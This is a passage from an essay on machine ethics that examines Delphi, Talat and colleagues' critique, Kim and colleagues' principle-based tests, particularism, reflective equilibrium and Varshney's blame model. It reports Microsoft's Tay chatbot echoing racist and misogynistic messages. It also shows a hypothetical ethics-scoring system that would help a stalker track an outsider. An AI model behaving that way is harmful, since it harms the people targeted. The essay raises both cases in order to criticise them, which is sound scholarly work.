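*A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021), a critique of Delphi, calls this kind of comparison a category error. In a contest that Francis Galton described in 1907, the average guess at an ox's weight was very accurate, but the ox had a single weight that anybody could check. Even if moral questions have true answers, averaging reduces only the errors that people don't share. Suppose each guess is off by a random amount, typically 100 pounds, and the ox's thick coat also makes everybody guess 50 pounds too high. With 400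 guesses, the random error in the average shrinks to about 5 pounds (100 / √400), but the shared error of 50 pounds remains, and somebody would have to weigh the ox to find it.

Whole societies have shared moral errors, and no instrument can detect them. A model trained on the judgments of a slaveholding society would have defended slavery, and more judgments from the same society wouldn't have corrected it. Someone who thinks the model should copy human judgment can reply that people used their own moral judgment to recognize that slavery was wrong. That is a good reply, but it changes what the model should copy from what people think today to what they would conclude after argument and criticism.

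### Does predicting a judgment amount to making one?

Talat and colleagues also deny that Delphi merely describes opinion, because anyone who reads "it's wrong" is told how things ought to be, wherever the answer came from. They add that some of its answers aren't moral judgments. For example, Delphi calls it "bad" to drink soy milk if you have a soy allergy, which is unwise but hardly unethical.

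Jiang and colleagues answer that someone can report a moral belief without promoting it. Since 1981, the World Values Survey has asked thousands of people for their moral views and published the prevailing answers by country or region. Its researchers would probably deny endorsing those answers. Jiang and colleagues likewise don't endorse using Delphi to make decisions for people.

The comparison to a survey suits some systems better than Delphi. Readers of a survey can learn who answered, when, and how opinion divided, while Delphi's users see only "it's rude". A hybrid that predicts "70% of American respondents would accept this" is much closer to a survey, but this no longer holds once a program uses the prediction to choose a patient. Delphi's builders also went beyond pure imitation. They concede that they applied a prescriptive standard by testing it against the Universal Declaration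 of Human Rights, which excludes the opinions of people who support slavery.

Talat and colleagues' remaining objection is that people need to be able to contest a moral verdict, because moral views change through debate. More accurate predictions wouldn't answer this objection, and *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022), the conference version of their critique, calls such models "unsafe at any accuracy". The crowdworkers whose answers trained the model don't know about its new verdicts or control them, and no one has to defend the averaged view because no particular person holds it.

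Some people would rather build safety into machines directly, as engineers did with seat belts, which protect people without any moral reasoning. That works for many products, but some machines will have to choose between people. Awad and colleagues expect a shortage of carers to bring more robots into hospitals and nursing homes. If two patients call at once, a robot needs some basis for deciding which one to go to first.

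### Principles from argument, facts from data

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, argue that data alone can't justify a machine's moral model, because purely factual premises never entail a moral conclusion. For example, the fact that many people deceive their customers doesn't imply that anyone should. Adding the premise "machines ought to have our values" would allow a moral conclusion, but that premise is itself a moral claim and needs a defence.

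Behaviour is an especially poor guide to values. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from people on Twitter, and when some of them sent it racist and misogynistic messages, it sent similar ones back until Microsoft shut it down. People also act against their own principles without noticing. A manager who sincerely believes in equal treatment may still rate women's applications lower, and a system trained on the manager's decisions would copy the prejudice but not the belief.

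Kim and colleagues therefore use principles and data for separate purposes. They describe a decision as an action plan, which states the agent's reasons and what the agent will do when those reasons apply. They use moral principles to derive a test proposition for each plan, a claim that must be true if the plan is ethical. Researchers then use data to check whether the claim is true.

One of the principles is generalisation. Agents must be able to believe, rationally, that their reasons would still hold if everyone with the same reasons acted the same way. Suppose an ambulance's plan is to use its siren whenever that would get it there sooner. Let C(a) mean that the siren would save time for agent a, and A(a) that a uses it. (For a self-driving ambulance, the agent is the software's designer.) The test proposition is

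◇ₐP(∀x(C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a)).

Here C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x) means that x takes C as justifying A, ∀x means "for every agent x", and ∧ means "and". P means "it is physically possible that", and ◇ₐ means "a can rationally believe that". In words, the agent a can rationally believe that every ambulance could use its siren whenever it would save time, including on the way to lunch, and that the siren would still save time for a.

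Nobody can observe such a world, but researchers could ask drivers how they would react. If most would start ignoring sirens, the proposition is false and the plan is unethical. A narrower plan to use the siren only in emergencies would probably pass because drivers would still make way.

The data show what drivers would do, but not whether generalisation is the right test. Kim and colleagues argue briefly that if a reason justifies an act for one agent, it must justify that act for anyone to whom the reason applies, and they refer readers elsewhere for a full defence.

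John's tour boat is a hard case for them. The new motor oil raises his profits even if all the fishermen use it too, so his reason still holds and his plan passes. Their other two principles, maximising utility and respecting other people's autonomy, don't obviously forbid it either, since nobody else is using the oil. Yet most participants rejected John's act when the fishermen were interested in the oil. A survey can't refute a moral principle, but a designer would want a strong argument before overruling that many people.

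Some questions that seem factual are also partly moral. In another example, a pedestrian runs in front of a car while a second car follows closely. Braking passes the autonomy test because the driver can rationally believe that it might not cause a crash, even if a crash is likely. Not braking fails because the driver can't rationally believe that the pedestrian would be safe. But suppose each bad outcome has a probability of 95%. If a 5% chance of avoiding it is enough, both options pass, and if it isn't, both fail. Crash statistics aren't enough to decide how small a chance a driver may rely on, because that is partly a moral question.

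### Could any list of rules be enough?

Kim and colleagues hold that moral reasoning is fundamentally rule-based, but particularists doubt that rules can capture it. According to the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, a feature's moral weight changes with its context. For example, the pleasure an act gives someone usually counts in its favour, but a person's pleasure in tormenting a cat makes the act worse. John McDowell argues that no finite set of rules captures what a virtuous person understands.

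This is a problem for a simple weighted sum, which gives pleasure the same weight everywhere. A designer could fix the example by adding a term for pleasure and cruelty together:

value = pleasure − 3 × cruelty − 2 × (pleasure × cruelty)

If each feature is either 0 or 1, pleasure now adds a point to a harmless act and takes a point from a cruel one.

Particularists will answer that the next case needs another term. Ten features already have 45 pairs and 120 triples, but the number of possible terms is finite. If ten yes/no features are all that matter, a table with 1,024 rows can give the right verdict for every situation, however the features interact. Context-dependence alone therefore doesn't show that rules are inadequate. Their argument also requires that nobody can list all the relevant features in advance. That is plausible, since a designer who had thought of pain, consent and broken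 promises might still have forgotten humiliation.

Defeasible rules relax this demand. The rule that pleasure counts in favour of an act can be a default, which another rule overrides in cases of cruelty. An advisor can add further exceptions later, as in GRACE. As Kim and colleagues note, particularists readily grant that people use rules in moral reasoning. They can accept a list of defaults as a useful summary of past cases and still deny that it determines the right judgment in a new case.

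A designer could instead let a neural network learn how features interact. Delphi's verdicts on killing a bear vary with the reason for killing it, as a particularist would expect. But its verdicts also vary with irrelevant details. Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi labels practising the drums okay at 12:15 pm and rude at 12:30 pm, and that it wrongly changes its verdict on killing a bear if the bear is ugly. Particularism provides no general way to check that a verdict depends on the right details. Rules let people find out beforehand how a system will treat them, which is a reason to use rules even if they are incomplete.

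### Correcting principles and judgments together

John Rawls proposed a method now known as reflective equilibrium. When a principle conflicts with a considered judgment about a case, the reasoner revises whichever seems less secure, and continues until principles and judgments fit together. Awad and colleagues want to apply this method with computational models, and they use kidney allocation as an example.

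Suppose a designer builds a program on the principle of arranging as many transplants as possible and has it break ties in favour of healthier patients, as the public prefers. The designer tests it on 100 well-off and 100 poorer patients who need the same 90 kidneys. If 60 of the well-off patients and 30 of the poorer ones have no other illness, those 90 get all the kidneys, and only a third go to poorer patients. Awad and colleagues imagine a discovery of this kind, though without these numbers. It might make people aware of a concern they had never stated, such as that patients shouldn't lose out because of illnesses that poverty caused. The designer then formalises this concern, adjusts the program and tests it again.

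A descriptive model of moral judgment is useful even to someone who doesn't want a machine to copy that judgment. In another example, a learning program identifies the factors that influence decisions about scarce hospital beds, including factors missing from the official guidelines. Some may be sound criteria and others biases, and ethicists and clinicians decide which are which, with input from the public.

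The method doesn't determine which principle or judgment to revise when they conflict. A solver could find the consistent set that gives up the least total weight, but only after somebody has assigned a weight to each principle and judgment. A designer who values health above fairness to the poor could reach an equilibrium in which the poorer patients still get a third of the kidneys. Two communities could also each reach a stable equilibrium and still disagree.

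Jiang and colleagues appeal to reflective equilibrium to defend training Delphi on conflicting judgments. Moral philosophers also begin with inconsistent intuitions and work towards consistent principles, so the conflicts needn't invalidate the approach. But Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi doesn't resolve inconsistencies in the way reflective equilibrium requires. Its training combines conflicting answers without anyone reconsidering them.

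### When a description becomes advice

Varshney bases advice for AI developers on a description of how people assign blame. He argues that people see AI systems as able to act deliberately but hardly able to suffer, which makes an AI the ultimate villain in a dyadic story. Since people can't morally punish or forgive a machine, they look for a human to hold accountable. He therefore recommends that developers name a single accountable person.

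He also wants safety policies to specify whom they protect. A system would work out who could suffer from a request, rather than check it against a list of forbidden topics, and so might catch dangers that nobody had listed. He warns that making too many decisions for users turns them from agents into patients, so a system should take the initiative only if they have agreed to delegate. Much of this advice is sensible whether or not the dyadic theory is true.

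Varshney's advice about failures is more troubling. Because of the side-effect effect, people tend to see intent behind harm, and he wants developers to counteract this. He advises them to control the system with fixed guardrails and be open about its limits. If the system causes harm, they should acknowledge it, explain it as a result of systematic constraints, and describe the AI's agency as bounded. In his notation, these measures perform do(A = 0), so that people see a failure as a systemic error instead of a moral wrong.

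But A stands for *perceived* intention, which a statement can change without changing what anybody did. Suppose a company releases a chatbot for tenants after skipping a test that would have shown it gives wrong eviction deadlines. A tenant misses a deadline and loses her home. If observers put intention at 0.6, vulnerability at 0.8 and harm at 0.7, wrongness is 0.34. An apology that blames the chatbot's technical limits might lower perceived intention to 0.1 and wrongness to 0.06, even though the company skipped the test.

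The same apology would be appropriate if the company had tested the chatbot carefully and couldn't have foreseen the error. The equation is the same in both cases because it has no variable for what the developers knew or intended. A designer could add one, A*, for the degree of intention or negligence that a thorough investigation would find, and approve a statement only if it brings A closer to A*. Lowering A from 0.6 to 0.1 would then count as misleading people if A* is 0.5, but as correcting a mistake if A* is 0.05. Varshney asks for transparency, so he presumably has honest statements in mind, but a developer who judged statements by how far they reduce W would have no reason to prefer honest ones.

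Some of Varshney's measures do more than change appearances. A guardrail that stops the chatbot from giving legal deadlines prevents harm. A named person who must answer for a release's failures takes on real responsibility if they can delay the release, but is otherwise only a scapegoat. The apology might not work, since Varshney writes that asking people to assume do(A = 0) fails to override the side-effect effect.

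### Which biases should a faithful model keep?

Varshney suggests that a system with conflicting obligations should compute the wrongness of violating each one and give priority accordingly. He also proposes measuring how much more vulnerable people consider members of their own group, and using those values in the calculation. Suppose a user asks for help tracking an ex-partner's phone. These ratings are invented:

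| Option | A | P | H | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse, which frustrates the user | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| Help, if the ex-partner belongs to the community | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Help, if the ex-partner is an outsider | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.03 |

The system refuses to help a stalker track the insider but helps a stalker track the outsider, although both targets are in the same danger. The scores may accurately predict the community's outrage, but a system that acts on them would help a stalker find anyone the community cares little about.

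Compassion fade, the claimed tendency to feel less outrage as victims multiply, raises a similar problem. Varshney treats it as established but cites no study. In the repaired formula with γ at 0.1, poisoning 1,000 people scores half as much as poisoning one. A charity might use such scores to predict which appeal will move donors. A safety system that used them to rank leaks would stop one that threatens a single person before one that threatens 1,000. A designer could keep γ at 0.1 for predictions and use a negative value for decisions, so that more victims make an act worse.

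Calling a pattern in people's moral judgments a bias presupposes a standard that it violates. Kim and colleagues discuss "bounded ethicality", in which unconscious influences lead people to behave unethically and against their own moral beliefs. Researchers could therefore show people the patterns in their answers and ask whether they stand by them. Many would presumably reject caring less about 1,000 victims than about one, but would defend caring more about their own children than about strangers. Since people's answers vary from day to day, researchers would have to ask more than once. A designer who removed only the patterns that people consistently reject would still be copying human judgment, but it would be judgment that people had reflected on. This might address Kanwal and colleagues' worry that imitation reproduces the limits of human cognition.

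Asking people to review their answers wouldn't remove prejudices they endorse. Talat and colleagues point out that in some parts of Europe a majority holds anti-Roma views, and many of those people might review their answers and stand by them. To exclude such a prejudice, a designer needs a principle such as equal moral standing, and has to defend it by argument because the survey results will be evidence against it.
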